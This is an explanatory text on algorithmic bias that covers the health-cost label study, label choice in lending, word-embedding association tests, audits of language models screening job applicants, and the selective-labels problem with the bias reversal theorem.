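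Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much of the spending gap came from prejudice. Poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, work and child care. Black patients also have less trust in the health system, for historical reasons, and research has found that physicians perceive them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests a problem with access.

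To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing the label

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurance claims record costs accurately, and hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. The Society of Actuaries reviewed ten widely used algorithms and judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care.

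The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They set aside a third of the data to test the models. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

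| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was built to predict, but it also has some ability to predict the others. A hospital comparing their overall accuracy might see little reason to prefer one, yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, where it reaches 26.7%. That is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the coming year, which a hospital choosing patients in advance has to predict.

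The researchers reported their findings to the developer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the features or the training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

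A misleading label also changes which features are worth including. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from the hospital and goes less often. Adding distance to the table makes the predictions of cost more accurate but the predictions of need worse, because it moves the distant patient down the list. Adding a relevant fact, such as the missing rent column, improves the decision only if the label measures what the decision is about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health-cost case to study how the choice of features affects who gets into the programme.

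Other common labels have similar defects. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings and policing tools that predict recorded crime. Suppose residents of two districts commit 100 offences each, but police detect 20 in the district with more patrols and 10 in the other. A model trained on these records will predict twice as much crime in the first district.

### What the doctors changed

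Enrolment did not depend on the algorithm alone. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, doctors saw further information from medical records and insurance claims and could recommend enrolment. A doctor might notice that a patient was sicker than the score suggested. The researchers compared the people who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with several simulated groups of the same size.

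| How the hospital fills the places | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with the same scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with the same scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant. The third row shows that the doctors could have corrected much more while still following the scores. They were not responsible for all of the shortfall, since enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended and whether they had kept the same insurance.

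These figures are a reason to be cautious about human review as a safeguard. The doctors reviewed a list that the algorithm had already sorted, and a better label would have changed the result far more than their review did.

### Health algorithms since 2019

KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, a health services company, and reported that health systems used its algorithm for 100 million people. According to the AI Incident Database, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. The researchers began working unpaid with Optum on a better measure of health, and hoped that other companies would follow.

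Testing for the problem has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity that compares possible labels before anyone builds a full model. Its developers tested it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, balanced by race, or 3% of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions.

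Hospitals have been slower to check their algorithms for bias. Tradeoffs (2023) reported that the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centres, and only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms. These centres are among the best equipped to check, so smaller hospitals probably did no better.

US regulation first tightened and then loosened. ACR's *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use* (2024) explains that in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required health care providers to avoid biased decisions when they use "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI and simpler software. The HHS Office for Civil Rights said in a letter that it regulates how providers use these tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves. In 2026, HHS issued a rule on Title VI,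 the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the rule removes disparate impact as a way of establishing discrimination. This matters for cost-based scores because an algorithm that excludes race and predicts spending would be hard to challenge as disparate treatment.

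More of the responsibility now falls on the hospitals that buy the software. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unequal results. The paper gives hospital leaders a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample clauses for contracts with its developer. Asking what label a score predicts would be enough for a hospital to catch the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

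### Is an accurate prediction of an unequal world unfair?

Better labels would help in all the cases so far, because a panel's grade is a poor measure of merit and cost is a poor measure of illness. Now suppose employers pay members of group A €3,000 a month and members of group B €2,500 for the same work. People who earn €3,000 have an 85% chance of repaying a certain loan, and people who earn €2,500 have a 75% chance, regardless of group. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80%, so it approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B.

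Every entry in the bank's table is correct, and the table has plenty of rows from both groups. Income accounts for the whole difference in repayment, so adding a column for group membership would not change any prediction. The only problem is the wages, which the bank does not set.

In 2016 three computer scientists, Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, named two opposing assumptions about such data. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records describe people fairly. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups do not differ in the qualities that ought to matter, so any recorded difference comes from injustice or mismeasurement. Nobody can tell from the data which assumption is right, because those qualities cannot be observed directly.

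The best argument for using the records as they are is that borrowers have to repay out of the wages they receive. If the bank lends to 100 people in group B, 25 of them will default, and a default can leave them worse off than a refusal. A score that ignored low wages would not raise anyone's pay, and it would hide evidence of the injustice from anyone trying to correct it. Lending by group would also target the injustice poorly, since it would help a well-paid member of B and do nothing for a member of A whose employer underpays him.

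On this view, the right label is the most accurate available measure of the result that the decision depends on. For the bank, that result is repayment. Someone who takes records at face value should still reject a label that measures something else, such as health costs, which do not measure illness even when they are recorded accurately.

The opposing argument starts with the 75 people in group B who would have repaid but do not get a loan. Employers have already underpaid them, and the refusal is a second harm from the same wrong. At equal wages, 85 of the 100 would repay, so ten of the 25 expected defaults result from the employers' conduct rather than the borrowers' unreliability. The refusals may also add to inequality, because people who cannot borrow to start a business or train for a better job will have lower incomes later, and the next model's data will accurately record those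 incomes too.

This view implies a different label, such as whether a person would have repaid at fair wages. Nobody can observe that, so its supporters have to estimate it or require equal selection rates. In the example, the corrected score would be 85% for everyone and the bank would approve all 200 applicants. Counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1, the bank would make 25 on group A (85 earned minus 60 lost) and lose 25 on group B (75 earned minus 100 lost). It would be left with no profit, and a competitor that lent only to group A could undercut it. Anyone who proposes a corrected label therefore also has to say who should bear the cost, which might be the bank, its other customers or the state.

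The argument from injustice is stronger when the institution making the prediction also caused the difference, as in Fazelpour and Danks's example of a university whose own racism held students back. It is also stronger in admissions and hiring than in lending. A bank needs to know whether a borrower can pay next month, but a college usually wants to know what an applicant could achieve with good teaching, which their record from a bad school may not show.

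Part of the disagreement can be tested. Suppose applicants from group B score 10 points lower on an entrance test because their schools were worse. If they then do as well at college as group A applicants who scored 10 points higher, the test understates their ability, and someone who takes the records at face value has reason to correct for it. If they do only as well as group A applicants with the same score, the test predicts equally well for both groups, and the argument for a correction has to be based on justice alone.

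As in the university example, much also depends on how people use the prediction. Black patients in the hospital study had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and that gap may be partly due to injustice. A model that predicts illness reproduces the gap, so more Black patients are offered a place in the programme.

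## What do language models inherit from human text?

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Each position in the billions of pages it trains on is a case, the words before that position are the features, and the word that follows is the label. Such a model can learn a stereotype from how people usually write about men, women, ethnic groups and jobs, even if no recruiter or doctor has judged anybody.

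### How associations form

Suppose 100 sentences in the training text begin with "The nurse said that", and 80 of them continue with "she" and 20 with "he". The most accurate prediction is an 80% chance of "she". Part of the imbalance reflects who works as a nurse and part may reflect what writers assume, but the model cannot separate the two using the text alone. If a program always writes the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, making its output more one-sided than the training text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a similar finding that systems for labeling images showed more gender bias than their training data.

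Associations also form between words that rarely share a sentence. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, which works like a position in space. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes embeddings with 300 dimensions, in which words with similar meanings lie close together. Training positions each word according to the words around it in text, so "engineer" and "he" end up near each other if they tend to appear around the same words. One well-known set of embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

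Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this observation into a measurement in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer a person's associations from how quickly the person sorts words into categories. Their version, the word-embedding association test, replaces reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It needs two sets of target words, such as technical jobs (X) and caring jobs (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as male words (A) and female words (B). The association of a single word *w* is:

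*s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B*

The result for the two sets of target words is:

*effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y*

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.40 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, so its association is +0.15. If the associations are +0.05 for "programmer", −0.05 for "teacher" and −0.15 for "nurse", the averages are +0.10 for the technical jobs and −0.10 for the caring jobs. The difference of 0.20, divided by a standard deviation of 0.11, gives an effect size of about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst shuffles the target words between the two sets many times and counts how often a difference this large appears.

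Caliskan and colleagues first tried the test on a harmless association and found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50, p < 10⁻⁷). The method also reproduced human associations about people. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) mentions that words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science than their female counterparts were.

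*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test mixes prejudice that writers express openly with associations they are unaware of. The test is also limited as evidence of discrimination because it measures associations, not decisions. An effect size of 1.5 does not measure how much an applicant's name reduces her chance of an interview.

### How companies train a model further

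A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict words. If a prompt asks which of two applicants to interview, the model might add a third résumé instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

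Many of the examples teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, including prejudiced ones, so it may learn to reject stereotypes about women or Black people in conversation. It may not necessarily compare two résumés fairly when nobody has mentioned prejudice.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) studied this with a correspondence audit, an experiment in which researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a first and last name typical of Black Americans and the other had names typical of white Americans. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring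 manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

Fourteen models from eight companies each judged all 24,024 pairs. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs. The table shows which group got more interviews and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Favoured by race | Favoured by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
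| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37* | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black, 0.40* | Not reported |
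| Qwen 3.5 397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

*Not significant after a correction for testing many models.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, is the only model that favoured white and male applicants. It favoured white applicants about as much as human employers have in field experiments. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear racial gap. Gaps by race and sex tend to correlate across models, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of a common cause.

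Most pairs do not contribute to the gap, because both applicants get the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo answered differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white applicant in 953 and the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. GPT-5.4-mini answered differently in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, but these split almost evenly between the two groups, 871 to 904. Names can therefore affect individual applicants even when there is almost no overall gap. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to an identical request, and sending each résumé twice would show how much.

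The claim that models changed direction after 2023 depends on a single model from that year. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 study of a few models that found no detectable bias by race or sex, although its résumés also differed in qualifications. The data are also inconsistent, since GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, even though the résumés were of the same kind. Small differences between the two columns therefore deserve little weight.

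Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias in the text and has since brought models closer to neutrality, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo had already been trained on human preferences, so the comparison is not between models with and without that training. Newer models also differ in size and training text.

### Comparing models before and after later training

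A better test compares a base model with the finished version of the same model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations, and the résumés directly stated each applicant's sex, race and disability status. In the base models, being a woman raised the odds of selection by about 3%, and being Black by about 2%. Later training increased these advantages to about 13% and 10%. The penalty for a disability grew from about 3% to 8%.

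These increases look large because the base models chose almost at random, so they showed little preference for anything, including qualifications. Later training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The advantages of women and Black applicants grew about fivefold, only slightly more than the weight on qualifications. The disability penalty grew about two and a half times, so it shrank relative to that weight.

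Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish in full. In 110,295 examples about safety, arguments for a group's equal standing concerned disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This is consistent with the penalty, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not add examples about disability and retrain the model.

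*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten base models with their finished versions, but used names to indicate race and sex, and graduation years to indicate age. Later training shifted choices towards Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this shift came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had selected Black applicants about 7 points less often. Later training removed that penalty. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, and about half of that came from a single model.

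The results for race differ partly because the studies indicated race in different ways. The phrase "Black or African American" on a résumé resembles the texts about equality in a model's later training more closely than a surname does. Both studies also complicate the idea that models start out with society's prejudice and then unlearn it. The base models in each study, taken together, treated Black and white applicants almost equally, even though they had learned from human text. Because base models choose so erratically, this is weak evidence that their text contained no bias, but it does show that a bias in text need not produce the same bias in hiring.

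Bone and colleagues found that later training changed the models' treatment of age most consistently. It made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, and the average shift was 3.6 points. In Olmo, whose intermediate versions are published, the shift happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base model selected older applicants 5.1 points less often than younger ones. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 10.1 points, and the remaining stages reduced it only to 9.3. Fine-tuning also improved the model's use of qualifications more than any other stage, so developers cannot simply skip it.

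The finished models also agreed with each other more. Bone and colleagues found that 5.6% of applicants would be chosen less than half the time by at least nine of the ten base models. With the finished models, the share rose to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, but the share was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). Someone rejected by one prejudiced employer can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers use similar models. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

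### Signals other than names

A person's dialect can reveal their group when their name does not. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested language models with African American English in 2024, and the models suggested less prestigious jobs for its speakers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds that telling the models to be fair only hid the bias. An audit that changes only the name would miss this dialect bias, because both résumés it compares are in standard English.

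Another approach is to test associations indirectly. When asked directly, most current models will answer that women are as suited to science as men. In an indirect test, the model matches words such as "laboratory" and "kitchen" with names such as Paul and Anna. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Keita and colleagues, reported that models that pass direct tests still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. The method adapts the idea behind the word-embedding test for models whose embeddings outsiders often cannot inspect.

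Whether a model favors men or women can also depend on what the employer asks it to do. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording, so a woman might be a "people manager" and a man a "technical lead". All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for men, but in the test by Gao and colleagues it gave women more interviews.

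Part of the salary gap came from the wording. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, three of four models gave a higher estimate for a male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. The estimates may be fairly accurate forecasts, since men earn more on average. But an employer who based an offer on such a forecast would pass the existing pay gap on to the next employee.

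### Other countries and unequal applicants

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models Japanese instructions and résumés in the standard Japanese format. Applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, even though women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan. The difference was significant in four of the five models, and instructing the models to ignore the applicant's name and sex did not significantly reduce it.

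Removing the names inevitably eliminated the gap, because nothing else distinguished the male and female résumés. A real résumé without a name may still mention a women's college or a men's football team. The résumés also described American careers that a language model had rewritten in Japanese, so the study is a better test of the language than of Japanese working life.

In India, surnames can indicate caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. It found no significant difference overall in four models, but individual scores could differ widely. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same résumé, while another favoured the applicant with the protected group's surname by a similar margin. The researchers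 picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that scores are unstable but not that caste lowers them.

Most audits compare equally qualified people, but real applicants differ in their qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore added or removed up to three relevant qualifications. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the better applicant 96% of the time. When one applicant was clearly better, the models' mistakes favoured each race and sex at similar rates.

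The differences appeared when two applicants were equally good. When the models had to choose, they generally selected white men least often, although GPT-5 was nearly even. If the résumés signalled race and sex through awards or memberships and the models could decline to choose, they still wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of cases and applicants from the other groups in 24% on average. Castleman and colleagues suspect "over-alignment", in which attempts to reduce bias lead a model to put identity above qualifications. Their results support the narrower conclusion that identity mostly worked as a tie-breaker, which can still matter a great deal when hundreds of similar people apply for one job.

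### Gone, masked or overcorrected?

If a model treats Black and white names equally, the bias it inherited from text may be gone, or something else may be cancelling it out. A test of names cannot distinguish between the two. Suppose an inherited association changes a Black applicant's chance of an interview, and later training adds a correction that offsets it but is triggered only by a recognisably Black name. The test would find no bias, but the model could still discriminate by dialect, which triggers the association without the correction.

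| What happened to the bias | Inherited effect | Correction for names | Result with names | Result with dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Masked and overcorrected | −2 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| Gone, but replaced by a new bias | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The first two models look identical in an audit of names, and so do the last two, but an applicant who writes in African American English would fare very differently under each model. "Overcorrected" is also ambiguous, because a model can favour Black names while still penalising other signs that someone is Black.

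The findings on dialect and indirect associations support the view that bias was masked rather than removed in the models tested, but they do not show that this is true of models released since. The reversed gaps that Gao and colleagues found are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that bias is gone, in which a model ignores race altogether. Choosing between equally qualified people by race or sex is disparate treatment, whichever group benefits.

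A reversed gap could have an explanation other than overcorrection. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women and Black applicants grew with the applicant's skills, and that applicants from these groups did relatively worse when the résumé listed no work experience. If later training had taught models to add a fixed bonus for these groups, the advantage would be about the same on every résumé. Human evaluators sometimes judge qualifications in light of an applicant's background, as with the two college applicants who had the same SAT score but came from very different neighbourhoods. The models may have learned this kind of inference from text, and later training may have strengthened it along with the weight they give to qualifications.

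To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same model the same applicants and vary how race is signalled, using names in one test, dialect in another and stated race in a third. If the bias is gone, it should not appear in any of these tests, or in salary estimates and word-matching tasks. Researchers could also train a finished model a little further on text unrelated to race or sex. If the old preference returned, that would suggest that earlier fine-tuning had only hidden it.

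The most direct experiment would train several copies of one base model, leaving examples about race out of one copy's training data and examples about disability out of another's. The openly published data for Olmo make this possible. If the preference for Black names disappeared in the first copy, the examples about race would be the cause. If it remained, it would more likely come from the text used to train the base model or from learning to assess qualifications.

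## Does a model trained on prejudiced decisions always inherit the prejudice?

No. A program that copies a prejudiced person's decisions will usually copy the prejudice too, as the admissions program at St George's did. But a model that learns from how the chosen people turned out can favour the group the decision-maker disfavoured. This effect, called bias reversal, can happen because a prejudiced person's choices about who gets the job or the loan also determine whose results the model learns from.

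### Results that only some people get

The selective labels problem affects courts as well as lenders. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant will miss his hearing only if the judge releases him. Hiring and police searches have the same problem, but prejudice does not affect the records in the same way in all of these settings.

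| Decision | Who has a recorded result | What prejudice does to a group's records |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Borrowers who got the loan | Fewer results, mostly from its strongest applicants |
| Job | Applicants who got the job | Fewer results, mostly from its strongest applicants |
| Bail | Defendants who went free | Fewer results, mostly from its lowest-risk defendants |
| Police search | People whom officers searched | More results, many from people who gave little cause for suspicion |

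The missing results matter more when decision-makers also rely on things that never reach the file, as judges do. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record, and the judge releases only the one whose family came to court. If he returns for his hearing, his file becomes evidence that people of this age, with this charge and record, are safe to release. A model trained on such files will underestimate the risk of releasing defendants whose families stay away.

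It is also hard to tell whether a model would do better than the judge, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 70. The analyst lets the model detain the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then compares the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. All of these people were released, so their outcomes are known. The method cannot show whether the model would be right to release any of the ten defendants the lenient judge detained. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as evaluating a new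 system with data collected under the old one.

Differences between judges can also reveal unequal treatment. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used these differences to estimate how many Black and white defendants would commit misconduct if judges released nearly everyone. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to disparate impact. A model trained on such a court's records therefore learns from an already unequal selection of defendants.

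### One manager, three models

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical résumés. A manager interviews everyone but keeps no notes. The interviews show how likely each person is to do well. In each group, 25 people have a 20% chance, 25 have 40%, 25 have 60% and 25 have 80%, so the average is 50%. The manager hires anyone from A with a chance of at least 40%, but requires at least 70% from B.

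The manager therefore hires 75 people from A, of whom 45 do well, and 25 people from B, of whom 20 do well. This example has all three sources of discrimination. The manager's prejudice is a social bias, the interviews are a hidden variable, and the missing results of rejected applicants create a selection bias.

The firm now trains a model on the résumés and group membership. Because the résumés are identical, the model gives one prediction for each group, and that prediction depends on the label.

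| What the model predicts | Records it uses | Group A | Group B | Prejudice against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person does well after being hired | The 100 people hired | 60% | 80% | Reversed |
| Whether the manager hires the applicant | All 200 applicants | 75% | 25% | Inherited |
| Whether the applicant both gets hired and does well | All 200 applicants | 45% | 20% | Inherited |

The first model favours group B because the manager hired only the best people from it. The model is still unfair, because it overestimates B by 30 percentage points and A by 10. A firm that relied on it would pass over applicants from A who were as good as those it hired from B.

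The second model reproduces the manager's choices. The third assumes that everyone the manager rejected would have failed. Medical researchers often make a similar assumption when they count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call the problem "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less often than others. Sick people in a rarely tested group then look healthy in the data, and a model trained on it could amplify the error.

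The errors also develop differently if the firm stops interviewing and relies on a model. Suppose 100 similar applicants from each group arrive every year, and the firm hires everyone from the group with the higher score. With the first model, it hires group B, and 50 of the 100 do well. B's success rate in the combined records falls from 80% to 56%, which is below A's 60%. The next year the firm hires group A, whose rate falls to 54%. Over time, both scores approach the true 50%. With the third model, the firm hires group A every year and counts all the rejected applicants from B as failures, so B's score falls from 20% to 10% after one year and 7% after two. The firm can correct an overestimate because it sees how the people it hires perform, but it never sees the evidence against an underestimate because it rejects the applicants who could provide it.

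### Why prejudice can improve a group's score

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that the pattern in the table holds much more generally. Their main example is police searches. An officer sees facts that the police record, such as a pedestrian's age and the location, and facts that they do not, such as how the person behaves. The officer estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband and carries out a search if it reaches a threshold:

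*threshold for white pedestrians = c*

*threshold for Black pedestrians = c − τ*

Here *c* is the cost of a search relative to the value of finding something, and *τ* (tau) is the strength of the officer's prejudice. A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband from the recorded facts and race, using only people officers searched. According to the theorem, as *τ* increases, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians with any given recorded facts falls or stays the same, while the predicted risk for white pedestrians does not change.

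The proof has four steps:

1. Take all Black pedestrians with the same recorded facts, and call their average chance of carrying contraband *μ*. For each person, let *u* be the difference between the officer's estimate and *μ*, which comes from the unrecorded facts.
2. The officer searches anyone for whom *μ + u* is at least *c − τ*. This is the same as searching anyone for whom *u* is at least *c − τ − μ*.
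3. The model learns the average among the people searched, which is *μ* plus their average *u*.
4. A larger *τ* lowers the cut-off for *u*, so the officer also searches people who seemed less suspicious than everyone searched before. Adding them cannot raise the average. The cut-off for white pedestrians does not contain *τ*, so their average stays the same.

If *τ* is at least as large as *c*, officers search every Black pedestrian. The model then learns the true average for Black people, but it still overestimates the risk for white people, because officers searched only the more suspicious ones. In hiring, prejudice raises the cut-off instead of lowering it, so the firm hires fewer people from the disfavoured group. Those it hires are better on average, which raises the model's prediction for the group.

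Rambachan and Roth also proved that a model trained on either of the other two labels inherits the prejudice. As *τ* grows, officers search a larger share of Black pedestrians and find contraband on a larger share of all Black pedestrians, so a model that predicts either figure will rate them as riskier. All three results still hold if officers make random errors in judging risk, as long as the errors meet fairly mild conditions.

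The theorem compares a prejudiced decision-maker with a less prejudiced one, and does not guarantee that the model will predict a higher chance for the disfavoured group than for the other group. Suppose the four sets of applicants from group B had chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. If a fair manager hired everyone with a chance of at least 40%, the model trained on those hired would predict 60% for A and 45% for B. If a prejudiced manager required 45% from B, the prediction for B would rise to 50%, still below A's 60%.

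### When reversal fails

The proof assumes that the results are accurate, that prejudice works by shifting a threshold, and that the model can identify each person's group. Variations on the original hiring example show what happens when one of these assumptions is false. In each variation, the model predicts success among the people hired.

| Change to the example | Group A | Group B | Outcome |
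|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | Reversal |
| Supervisors record only 12 of the 20 successes from B | 60% | 48% | Inheritance |
| The manager ignores B's interviews and hires 25 people at random | 60% | 50% | Inheritance |
| The firm deletes the column for group membership | 65% | 65% | Neither |

The second row matters most in practice because a firm rarely has a perfect measure of success, and it may use ratings from supervisors who share the hiring manager's prejudice. In policing, officers might plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore contraband they find on white pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth exclude such cases from their theorem.

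In the third row, the manager is prejudiced in a different way. He gives no attention to applicants from B, so the few he hires from that group are no better than the rest of it. Similarly, a loan officer might judge one group by a stereotype, or find its members harder to assess. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that these kinds of discrimination may lead to different conclusions.

The last row is an extreme case because identical résumés contain no proxies for a person's group. If proxies reveal the group completely, deleting the group column changes nothing and the reversal remains. Such proxies would help the disfavoured group here, although people usually regard them as a source of discrimination.

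If the proxies are imperfect, the resulting predictions could favor either white or Black people. Suppose most white pedestrians are in the north of a city, most Black pedestrians are in the south, and the model uses only location. If prejudiced officers do their extra searches on Black people in the north, and those searches find little, the predicted risk falls for everyone in the north, which mostly benefits white people.

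### A simulation with New York police searches

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorem on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Between 2008 and 2013, the police recorded more than four million stops and more than 350,000 searches. The researchers used the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, for which they knew whether the officer had found contraband.

They split these records into two parts and trained a model on the first to predict contraband from age, sex, build, race, time, location and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. This model then acted as the officer for the second part and selected which searches to keep. The researchers hid the results of the others. To make the simulated officer more prejudiced, they lowered the search threshold for Black people and raised it for white people. The officer always searched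 half of the sample, but the proportion of searches that were of Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

Finally, they trained new models without the officer's stated reason, which stood in for the unrecorded interview. As the prejudice increased, the model that predicted contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the model that predicted searches and the one that predicted searches that found contraband both placed more.

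The simulation shows that reversal can occur with realistic features and limited data. It does not show that any police department's model has reversed its officers' prejudice, because the simulated officer behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Even the full sample was selective, because real officers had chosen whom to search.

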